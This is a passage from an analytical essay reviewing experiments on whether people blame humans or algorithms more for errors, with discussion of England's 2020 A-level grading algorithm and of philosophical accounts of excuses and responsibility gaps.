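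That estimate rests on only 12 of the studies, and their results varied more than chance would produce. It also combines blame for bad outcomes with credit for good ones. In nine of the 12, participants only imagined the interaction, and the average difference was 0.63 standard deviations. In the three where they dealt with a partner in real time in a laboratory, it was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from people reading stories, though three studies are too few to show that it disappears in real encounters.

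Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between trust in machines and trust in people, in either what participants said or what they did. People can apparently rely on a machine as much as on a person while holding it less responsible. But none of the pooled studies used generative AI, and people may see more of a mind in a system that talks fluently.

### Making the AI seem human

In 2020, only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center got priority doses of the COVID-19 vaccine, although the priority list included some administrators and remote workers. The hospital's leaders apologised and pointed to a complex algorithm. Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

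Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, starts from this case and asks whether people blame an AI more, and the humans behind it less, when they think it has a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility, on average, and assigned the company about three points less. The programmer's and the government's shares didn't change significantly.

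This was only a correlation, so Joo next described the AI to some participants as more human. They read that the system allocating vaccines was a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed it about two-thirds of a point more, on a seven-point scale, than participants who read about an unnamed program. This time participants rated each party separately, and those who read about Tay did not blame the company less.

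In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child, and the shares again had to total 100 percent. Giving the AI a name and a love of the guitar raised its share and lowered the company's. Both results were only just significant on one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and would not have met the usual threshold on two-sided tests.

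The finding that a human-like AI attracts more blame is fairly solid, since it appeared in all three studies. The evidence that this shields the company is weak, because the company's blame fell only in the studies where shares of blame had to add up to 100, so extra blame for the AI had to come out of someone else's share. Even in those studies, participants held the company more responsible than the AI. Srinivasan and Abi's results are also evidence against shielding, because people thought worse of the investment company when its algorithm was called Charles.

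### Less anger for the same harm

If people are easier on machines, an organisation could automate a decision, cause the same harm and face less anger. Srinivasan and Abi come close to recommending this when they advise managers to respond to an algorithm's error by stressing the algorithm's role and its lack of agency, unless the algorithm seems human or does a subjective or interactive task.

This matters because, as Bigman and colleagues note, moral outrage moves people to punish unfair treatment and organise against it. If a biased recruiter rejects a woman, others may be willing to join her in a boycott. If an algorithm rejects her for the same reason, fewer people may be angry enough to help, although the algorithm has probably rejected many more women than the recruiter has.

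The concern with cars is that manufacturers will have less reason to fix their software. American juries help set safety standards by deciding who pays after a crash, and Awad told the University of Exeter (2019) that the public "may unintentionally go soft" on the makers of automated vehicles. His co-author Iyad Rahwan suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that courts might do the same, and that regulators may need to step in. But their participants were members of the public reading short stories, whereas jurors hear evidence and arguments before deciding.

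An organisation that relied on this leniency could lose it if people learned that the algorithm was trained on past data, or thought the decision called for human judgement, as many decisions about jobs and university places do. Srinivasan and Abi studied single errors, so their results may not hold for a system that makes repeated errors. People who blame an algorithm less may also be keener to get rid of it, as they were in John's case.

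Promising more human oversight can also backfire. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people that Fiat Chrysler would respond to the cruise-control defect with closer supervision, either by managers or by technology. When an algorithm had caused the defect, participants rated the brand 4.13 if the company promised human supervision and 4.71 if it promised technological supervision. When employees had caused it, participants preferred human supervision, so people may just want the remedy to match the fault. Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, but concede that it may be what fixes the problem.

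## What decides which of the two is judged more harshly

Most experiments on trust and forgiveness find that people are harder on machines, while most experiments on blame and outrage find that people are harder on humans. These results conflict partly because the experiments measure different reactions. But the experiments also differ in the kind of harm, in whether a human or a machine usually does the job, and in whether the two act separately or together. Researchers have proposed each of these differences as the explanation.

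### Intention and outcome

The excavator and tsunami stories come from *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues. For the book, 5,904 people in the United States rated dozens of such stories, with 150 to 200 people rating each version. Other participants described the stories by picking four words from a list of 20, such as "violent", "unjust" and "obscene". The team used these choices to work out how far each story concerned physical harm, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

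Participants rated machines as more harmful and less moral than humans in stories about physical harm. They judged humans more harshly in stories about unfairness, such as biased hiring, university admissions and promotions, but Hidalgo (2021) says in a World Economic Forum article that people rated human bias as only "slightly more harmful and less moral" than machine bias. Participants also gave humans more credit for correcting a biased decision. Similarly, Bigman and colleagues found that companies got less credit when an algorithm had reduced inequality.

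Hidalgo and colleagues propose that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which would explain many of these differences. In their statistical model, a machine's action seems more wrong the more harm it does, and intention hardly matters. For a human, the model multiplies harm by intention, so an action seems very wrong only if it is both harmful and intended. In Scientific American, Hidalgo compares this to judging machines by a consequentialist morality, which looks at results, and people by a more Kantian one, which looks at means.

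A made-up example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose people rate harm from 0 to 10 and intention from 0 to 1. They rate wrongness as 0.6 times harm for a machine, and as harm times intention for a human. If the harm is 5, the machine's wrongness is 3 whatever its intention. The human's is 1 if the harm seems accidental (an intention of 0.2) and 4.5 if it seems deliberate (an intention of 0.9). People would then be harder on the machine after an apparent accident and harder on the human after an apparently deliberate wrong, without any general prejudice against either.

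The team also found that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's action, while their ratings of a machine's intention vary less. This suggests that when an underwriter wrongly refuses a woman's loan, people would judge him less harshly than software that made the same error if they think he misread a form, and more harshly if they think he is prejudiced.

The principle fits the stories about unfairness better than those about physical harm. Hidalgo and colleagues report that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people judged humans more harshly for unfairness, but not why they judged machines more harshly for physical harm.

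In one version of the tsunami story, a wave is heading for a town of 10,000 people. Either a politician or an algorithm decides whether to save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. When the evacuation failed, participants thought the politician and the algorithm had acted equally intentionally, but they considered the algorithm's decision less moral. When the choice was to save half the town, participants saw more intention in the politician's decision but judged the two about equally. Similar stories about a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

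Equal intention doesn't refute the model, because the model gives intention little weight for machines. The harm ratings are a bigger problem, because participants rated the failed evacuation as more harmful when the algorithm had ordered it, though the outcome was identical. Harm is one of the two ratings that go into the model, so some of the harsher judgement of machines comes from the harm ratings themselves, and the principle doesn't explain why they differ. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give the politician credit for trying to save everyone and see the algorithm as a defective system.

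Hidalgo's team also thinks the principle explains an older experiment about a runaway mine train. Its participants blamed a repairman for diverting the train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. But when the team repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. They found a stronger effect after adding a family tie to the story.

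Studies of machines that seem human provide stronger evidence that people look for intention in anything that seems to have a mind. If they do, they should judge a humanlike robot more as they would judge a person. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that Malle and colleagues (2016) found this when they varied a robot's appearance in a moral dilemma. The idea also fits Srinivasan and Abi's finding that an investment algorithm lost most of its advantage over human managers once they named it Charles.

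Hidalgo and colleagues themselves call the pattern "not 100 percent generalizable". They also fitted their model to the same American ratings it is meant to explain, so other researchers would need to test it on new stories.

### What people are used to

People may also be harsher on whichever decider is unusual. Humans have traditionally done most of the jobs in these experiments, so an apparent dislike of algorithms could partly be a dislike of the unusual option. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this by telling participants whether the human or the algorithm was the usual method.

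In their first experiment, 594 Americans read about a college that usually selected students using either human admissions officers or an algorithm. The text said that the usual method had been in place for ten years, was by far the most common (85 percent) and was one the system depended on. A state commission then tested either the human or the algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. Whichever it tested missed 16 of the 30. In the second experiment, 605 people read about a company that checks loudspeakers, where the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

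Severity in the table is the average of two six-point ratings, one of how serious the mistake was and one of how concerned participants were about continued use. The last two columns show how many participants still recommended the human or machine that made the mistake.

| Task | Usual method | Severity, human erred | Severity, algorithm erred | Recommended, human erred | Recommended, algorithm erred |
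|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

When algorithms were the usual method, the difference in severity shrank by more than half in both experiments, though people still judged the algorithm more harshly. In the admissions experiment, the difference shrank mainly because people were harsher on the human, whose severity rating rose by 0.37 points while the algorithm's fell by only 0.10. In the loudspeaker experiment, the two changes were about equal. Getting used to algorithms may make people harsher on humans without making them much more lenient toward algorithms.

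The recommendations changed far more. When algorithms were the usual method, participants no longer favoured the human for admissions and clearly favoured the algorithm for loudspeakers. Tariq and colleagues also asked whether the college or company should keep its usual method. In both experiments, participants were more willing to keep a method that had erred, whether human or algorithm, if it was the usual one.

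Tariq and colleagues suggest that people treat a mistake by the usual method rather like a failure to act, which they tend to excuse, and a mistake by the alternative as the result of somebody's choice. But participants also had sensible reasons to stick with the usual method. Replacing something a college depends on is costly, and a method most of the sector has used for years probably works reasonably well. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, and also that calling one option the industry's choice may have led participants to think there was a right answer. They did not preregister either experiment.

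Convention can't explain why some experiments find harsher judgements of humans. Most recruiters and drivers are human, so if people were harsher on whatever they are less used to, they would have been harder on the hiring algorithm in the experiments by Bigman and colleagues and on the automated car in those by Awad and Levine. Instead, they judged the humans more harshly. Convention is more useful for explaining why the penalty for machines is larger in some settings than in others. It may be small in consumer lending, where scoring models are long established, and larger in an office that has just bought its first scoring model.

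### Trust, blame and who else was involved

The choice of measure explains more of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would bet on a model again, which depends on how well people expect it to perform. Blame concerns what someone should have done last time, so a person can think without contradiction that software is blameless and that nobody should use it.

The two reactions can differ even when the same participants give both, as they did in John's case. In three stories about offensive advertisements, Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants disliked the human marketer and the AI about equally and thought neither more immoral, yet were eager to replace the AI with a human. By contrast, when algorithms were the usual method in the loudspeaker experiment, participants judged the algorithm's mistake more severely but were more willing to recommend the algorithm.

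The measure can't be the whole explanation, because experiments on blame also disagree with one another. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes by human drivers and automated vehicles in simple, novel and complex situations. Participants assigned more blame for mistakes in simple situations, as one would expect if blame depends on whether a mistake could have been avoided. But they blamed the automated vehicles more than the human drivers in all three kinds of situation, even though some situations could be harder for a machine and others for a human.

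Awad also co-wrote the paper in which drivers got more blame than their automated cars, so the conflicting results don't just reflect a disagreement between rival research groups. The stories differ in who was driving. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driver with a human driver. Awad, Levine and colleagues put two drivers in one car, and the machine's share of blame fell only when both had made a mistake. When a machine drives alone, there is no human driver to take some of the blame.

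This explains the extra blame on humans who share control, but not the extra blame on machines that drive alone. Franklin and colleagues' result is closer to Hidalgo's own self-driving stories, in which people were willing to completely excuse a human, but not a machine, for a clear accident.

*Who's to Blame?* covers a third arrangement, in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three experiments with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, the human and the machine either kept to a norm or broke it. In the first two experiments, participants blamed whichever had broken the norm, and breaking it increased blame by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third, more blame for one meant less for the other, again regardless of which was the machine.

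Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous. In the shared car, by contrast, one driver monitors the other, so participants may have blamed the human more because they thought a human in either role had a special duty to prevent the crash.

Their conclusion may be too strong, though. An experiment with around 200 people could easily miss a difference as small as the one in Awad and Levine's largest sample. The three experiments suggest that breaking a norm matters much more than whether the agent is a human or a machine, but they are weaker evidence that being a machine makes no difference.

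### Biased loan predictions

The results on bias conflict most directly. Bigman's and Hidalgo's teams both found that people judged biased humans more harshly than biased machines. But Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged biased loan predictions more harshly when they thought a statistical model had made them.

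Their 179 participants each saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, based on German credit records. For each one, they read a predicted chance of repayment from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". They estimated whether the prediction was right, with a bonus for the best performers, and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each marking a borrower who had repaid as a likely defaulter. In the unbiased version, two of the misjudged borrowers were men and two were women. In the biased version, the predictions were right about every man and wrong about every woman who had repaid.

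Participants rated the analyst and the model about equally until they saw an error. After that, they rated the model lower on accuracy, fairness and trustworthiness for real decisions, by 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations. Mok and colleagues also compared how far each participant's ratings fell after the first error. In the biased version, the model's fairness rating fell by 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's, and its accuracy rating by 0.71 more. In the unbiased version, the differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 and were not statistically significant.

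The evidence that bias in particular widens the gap is weaker than it looks. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people. The gap was significant in the biased version and smaller and non-significant in the unbiased one, but this does not establish that the two gaps differ. The comparison also stops at the first error, when participants in the biased version had seen just one creditworthy woman marked down and could hardly have recognised a pattern of discrimination.

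The overall result still needs explaining, since participants also rated the model as less fair than the analyst at the end of the task. One difference from the outrage experiments is that Mok and colleagues did not ask about anger, blame or motive. They asked whether predictions were accurate, fair and understandable, and whether a bank should use the model or analyst that made them. Someone could think a model's predictions very unfair and still be less angry than she would be at a sexist analyst, because she doesn't think the model dislikes women.

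Participants also learned about the bias in different ways, as the hiring vignette described the discrimination while the loan participants had to notice it across ten cases. The loan participants' written comments suggest that they noticed it more readily in the model than in the analyst. Of the comments that the researchers could classify, eight of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with four of 44 about the analyst. Two people even praised the biased analyst as fair. This may be because people expect a model to follow a rule, so they attribute several rejections of women to that rule, but see an analyst's errors as separate misjudgements. If so, the biased analyst escaped criticism partly because fewer people noticed the bias.

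The loan task is also closer to the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues than to a story about a moral wrong. Participants watched a series of predictions, four in ten of which were incorrect. That gave them reason to think about competence, and when people judge competence, they usually judge machines more harshly than humans for a mistake.

Of these differences, the choice of questions has the most support elsewhere, because John's case and the advertising stories show the same split between moral judgement and willingness to use a machine. Lower outrage at a biased model would then do little to reassure a bank, since customers could still consider the model unfair and want the bank to stop using it.

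### General preference and reactions to error

Two teams have pooled many experiments to find out when people prefer humans to AI. One team, Qin and colleagues (2025), argues in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The team tested this on 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025).

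The table shows the average preference in standard deviations after the team removed eight outlying results. A positive number means a preference for AI, and a negative number means a preference for humans.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems highly capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud but prefer a human for therapy and job interviews. This resembles Srinivasan and Abi's finding that people were more forgiving of a university's algorithm when it misjudged test scores than when it misjudged personality. A loan application could be either kind of task, since the bank may regard it as routine sorting while an applicant with an irregular income wants someone to consider her circumstances.

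Results vary a good deal within each category. In the one category that favours AI, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of comparable results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still show a preference for humans.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. Each effect size is the difference between responses to AI and to a human, in standard deviations. The average was −0.21, a fairly small preference for humans. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI falls at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human.

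That preference has weakened over time, especially in judgements of performance and competence, and is close to zero in the most recent years. It is also smaller in more realistic studies. People may have come to view AI more favourably, the systems may have improved, or researchers may have started asking about different tasks, which could change the average even if nobody's opinion changed.

The two teams disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while Qin's team, according to MIT, found that people appreciated physical robots more than intangible algorithms. This may be partly because the teams drew on different collections of experiments and Zehnle's team looked specifically at consumers. Given the disagreement, neither average is a safe guide to how people will respond to a particular system.

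Neither average measures how people react to an error. Qin and colleagues pooled the experiments by Dietvorst and by Renier with many others in which nobody made a mistake. In the Toronto loan task, participants had no detectable preference between analyst and model before the first error, but a clear one afterwards. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants relied more on language models than on people, even though early errors counted more heavily against the models. People could therefore lose their general aversion to AI and still punish its mistakes more heavily.

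## Whether a machine's error deserves a stricter standard

People often judge a machine's error differently from a person's, but the experiments can't show whether they are wrong to do so. A customer who stops trusting a scoring model after one mistake may be biased, or she may have a good reason to worry more about a machine's mistake than a person's.

### The case for one standard

A woman wrongly refused a mortgage loses the same house whether an underwriter or a scoring model made the error. If errors matter because of the harm they do, it is hard to see why people should tolerate more of them from an underwriter than from a model.

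A stricter standard for machines can also harm people. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse five applicants in every 100 and a model would wrongly refuse three. If a bank rejects the model because it considers three errors too many for a machine, it refuses loans to two more people in every 100 who would have repaid them.

Driverless cars raise the same problem with lives at stake. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, argued in 2016 against waiting for perfect cars, pointing out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a 2017 simulation by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared selling driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with holding them back until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Selling them early could save hundreds of thousands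 of lives over 30 years. RAND reports that, in the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These results come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve. They also concern when to allow a machine, which is a separate question from how to react when it makes a mistake. A regulator could allow cars that are 10 percent safer and still investigate their crashes more thoroughly than those of ordinary cars. A total also doesn't show who dies. Driverless cars could kill fewer people overall but more cyclists, and the cyclists might reasonably object.

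### When the same error repeats

Suppose 100 loan officers each decide 100 applications and get 5 percent wrong. Their errors are independent, meaning one officer's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Together they make about 500 errors across 10,000 applications. The bank then replaces them with one algorithm that decides all 10,000 applications and gets 3 percent wrong, or 300.

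The algorithm makes fewer errors in total, but they may all affect one type of person. Suppose 600 of the applicants are seasonal workers, and the algorithm wrongly refuses half of them because its formula counts a winter without wages as unemployment.

| | Officers' errors | Algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seasonal workers | 30 (5%) | 300 (50%) |
| 9,400 other applicants | 470 (5%) | 0 |
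| All 10,000 applicants | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) |

Everyone else is better off, but a seasonal worker is now ten times as likely to suffer an error. Previously, if one officer wrongly refused her, she could try another, and the chance of both getting it wrong was only one in 400. The algorithm will give her the same answer every time unless her details change.

A single error is therefore more informative when an algorithm makes it. Someone who sees an officer wrongly refuse a seasonal worker should still put the next seasonal worker's risk at 5 percent, since a different officer will decide. If the algorithm made the error, she should raise her estimate from 3 percent towards 50, but not all the way, because she can't tell from one refusal whether the winter wages, the applicant's age or something else caused it. Renier and colleagues guessed that people take one error as a sign that an algorithm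 is broken, and on these figures that reaction would be partly sensible.

The bank would still be sensible to keep the algorithm. If it sent the seasonal workers to officers and left everyone else to the algorithm, it would make about 30 errors in total, far fewer than the officers or the algorithm would make alone. The argument also doesn't justify the people in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues who bet against a model they had seen do better. Their bet covered all the remaining forecasts, so the overall record was what mattered.

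The example also assumes, in the officers' favor, that they make different errors. If they all learned the job from the same manual, or share a prejudice against seasonal workers, their errors will cluster too, and a second officer won't help.

Repetition also makes an error easier to find and repair. An auditor who compares 300 similar refusals may spot the pattern, and one change to the formula can correct them all, whereas scattered errors may have hundreds of separate causes. But wrongful refusals are rarely discovered unless somebody looks for the pattern.

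Some machines are easier to repair than others. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, points out that a programmer who writes a conventional program line by line can always find and fix its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, so people have to test its behavior to find out what it has learned. If it keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date. A bank's points-based scorecard is much more like a conventional program.

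### England's A-level grades in 2020

English pupils usually take A level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to choose students. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange grades without them.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how grades were decided. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model predicted the spread of grades in each subject at each school from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking then determined which pupil got which grade. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, including earlier years, the model gave more weight to the teachers'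 grades, because no model can reliably predict results for so few pupils.

Ofqual adjusted the teachers' grades because they were generally optimistic. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Using their grades unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. When pupils got their results on 13 August, about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades (39.1 percent) were lower than the teachers had proposed, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more.

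A grade lowered by Ofqual's model wasn't necessarily wrong. The Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) is a transcript of MPs questioning Ofqual. In it, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, imagined 1,000 pupils who each had an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them would slip up in the exam and get a B. The model aimed for a similar overall result without an exam, so it had to give Bs to pupils who could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. The number of disappointed pupils would be the same, but in a normal year each of them would have had a chance to earn the A.

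The method could also make the same error at every school with poor past results, by giving an exceptional pupil a lower grade because of how earlier pupils had done. One MP cited Ofqual's estimate that this affected about 0.2 percent of young people. Large colleges lost out too, because the model relied less on their teachers' generous grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools but only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

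Ofqual knew about the exceptional pupils before results day, which supports the claim that repeated errors are easier to find. Taylor described a way to identify them, by looking for schools that had not generally inflated their grades but had put one pupil far above the rest. Ofqual decided that these cases needed human judgement and left them to appeals.

Writing for the committee he chaired, Halfon (2020) criticised Ofqual in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* for not doing a proper trial run once it had the teachers' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found little human review of individual results before results day. All pupils received their grades at once, with university places at stake, so nobody could learn from the first few mistakes before the rest did harm.

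On 17 August Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also reissued grades based on what schools had submitted.

The teachers' grades had patterns of their own. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades had risen most at schools with lower past results, probably because they had more room to rise. Taylor told MPs that private schools had less of an advantage under the algorithm than under the unadjusted teachers' grades. The choice was therefore between two sets of systematic errors, and the teachers' errors mostly favoured the pupils, who had little reason to protest about a grade that was too high.

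The evidence that the algorithm put poorer pupils at a disadvantage is mixed, although many people believed that it had. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the adjustments were larger for better-off pupils at grades A and A*, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that the regulators' analyses did not find wider gaps between groups. The Office also worries that the backlash will make public bodies avoid statistical models even where the models would help, which is the harm that supporters of a single standard have in mind.

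### Excuses for people and for machines

People usually judge a mistake less harshly when they hear a good excuse. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who justifies what she did accepts responsibility but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), argued that people resent an injury because of the ill will or indifference behind it. An excuse removes the resentment by showing that the injury came from neither. People also suspend resentment towards small children, whom they don't yet hold to adult standards.

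An underwriter might misread a payslip at the end of a long shift. His tiredness shows that he meant the applicant no harm, and it suggests he would have got the case right in the morning. A scoring model doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't excuse its error, and the same error will probably happen again tomorrow. That seems to justify judging the model's error more harshly.

But the excuse affects both what we expect in future cases and whether we resent the mistake, and only the first applies to machines. The model has no excuse, so its mistake is a worse sign for future cases, as in the repeated-error argument. On Strawson's account, a scoring model was never a proper target for resentment, so it makes no sense to hold the lack of an excuse against it. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about responsibility for AI repeats older disputes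 about the importance of attitudes such as resentment.

It is fair to criticize the designers, but they may have excuses. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the teams behind the 2020 grades had acted with honesty and integrity. They had little time, limited data and no earlier attempt to learn from, and they were working during a lockdown. The fact that software doesn't get tired therefore doesn't show that its designers were negligent. A critic needs evidence of what the designers knew and could have done to show negligence.

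The evidence in Ofqual's case is mixed. Ofqual tested 11 or 12 models on data from earlier years before choosing one, but it couldn't claim not to have known about exceptional pupils at weak schools. Taylor apologised for the distress, but much of his answer to MPs was a justification in Austin's sense, because he maintained that the adjusted grades were fairer overall than the teachers' grades.

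Designers may also accept certain errors on purpose. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made sure it would rarely miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm is the victim of a deliberate trade-off, and so is a creditworthy applicant who falls just below a bank's cutoff. In such cases, the designers have to defend the trade-off, whether or not they were careless.

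We still have good reason to expect more care from designers than from an officer. An officer may have ten minutes for a file, while designers often have months and can test a model on old cases before it affects anyone. An error that a routine test would have exposed is hard to excuse. This justifies holding their preparation to a stricter standard, but it doesn't show that the finished machine has to make fewer errors than a human.

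### When nobody seems responsible

An underwriter who makes a mistake can explain himself and feel sorry, whereas software can display an apology but feels no remorse. Matthias raises the more serious worry that nobody else may be responsible for the software's mistake either.

He starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she can control, which means she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. The operating manual of an ordinary machine describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the results, but if a flaw makes the machine behave differently, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

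Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for something it couldn't have predicted or prevented. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face what he calls a responsibility gap.

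He accepts that some accidents already have no culprit. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody blames her. Society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make these cases far more common.

Danaher (2022) reviews several replies in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Sven Nyholm compares the people in charge of a machine to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling every action. Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget remain as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Daniel Tigard thinks there is no gap. In his view, people are responsible for an error if it can be traced to them. Otherwise, no one can properly be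 held responsible, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be.

Tigard's answer may not satisfy a wrongly refused applicant, who might want an explanation more than a culprit. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from the duties to explain a decision, answer for it in public and prevent further harm. A bank can assign these duties to someone even when nobody deserves blame.

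Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, where obligations conflict and every option involves some moral wrong. Deciding which patient gets the last ventilator is one example. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and others may punish her unfairly. A machine feels no distress, so letting it decide could spare people this burden, but only if nobody then looks for a person to blame. Danaher would allow this only for tragic choices and reliable systems. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgement, and that companies may try to pass off ordinary decisions as tragic ones.

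Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is usually just a mistake, because there was a right answer. The A-level grading was closer to a tragic choice, since keeping grades comparable with earlier years meant disappointing some pupils who might have earned an A. But the model was not very reliable. Halfon put its predictive accuracy at around 60 percent, averaged across subjects. Ofqual stressed that in tests on 51 of 55 A-level subjects, over 90 percent of predictions were within one grade.

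People did answer for those grades. Robert Halfon noted on his website that Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, had resigned by the time of the hearing. Taylor accepted a share of the responsibility. But the minister had set the policy and Ofqual had designed the model, so each could blame the other. Halfon's letter called for clear lines of accountability between them.

Ofqual had chosen how the model worked, and the model did not change its own rules in use, so this was not the gap Matthias described. Banks are in a similar position when they use a fixed scorecard and set the cutoff themselves. The worry that nobody will answer for an error is a good reason to name someone responsible in advance, but not a good reason to prefer loan officers who make more errors.

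## Who is blamed when a person and a machine decide together

A bank that wants to hold someone responsible for its scoring model's errors can easily blame the reviewer who approved the decision. He may have had only ten minutes to read the file and no part in building the model. How much blame he gets seems to depend on whether he followed the model's recommendation, and a reviewer who expects this may decide cases differently.

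### Four outcomes for a reviewer

A reviewer can follow the recommendation or override it, and his decision can turn out right or wrong.

| | Decision turns out right | Decision turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows | No blame, and little credit | He can point to the recommendation, so the model's designers or whoever set the cutoff may share the blame |
| Reviewer overrides | No blame, but few people notice his good judgement | He takes most of the blame, and the file shows that he rejected the advice |

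This assumes that someone discovers the error. In lending and bail, people mostly discover lenient errors, so the reviewer most at risk of blame is one who overrides the algorithm to approve a loan and then sees the borrower default.

In the case of the woman who scored 197 when the cutoff was 200, the reviewer calls her employer and then puts her risk of default at 5 percent, half the bank's limit. On the made-up figures used earlier, where the bank earns $500 from a good customer and loses $4,500 on a defaulter, lending to her is worth $250 on average. But the reviewer doesn't get the $250, and if he approves her, he has a one in 20 chance of having to explain why he overruled the model. If he refuses her, he will probably never have to explain anything. He could therefore refuse her while believing that the bank ought to lend. This would look like automation bias, but he has already spotted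 the model's error, so training him to spot errors wouldn't help.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether overriding a machine attracts more blame. They had about 2,000 US adults act as jurors in medical cases. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every story.

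When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants showed no similar leniency toward doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

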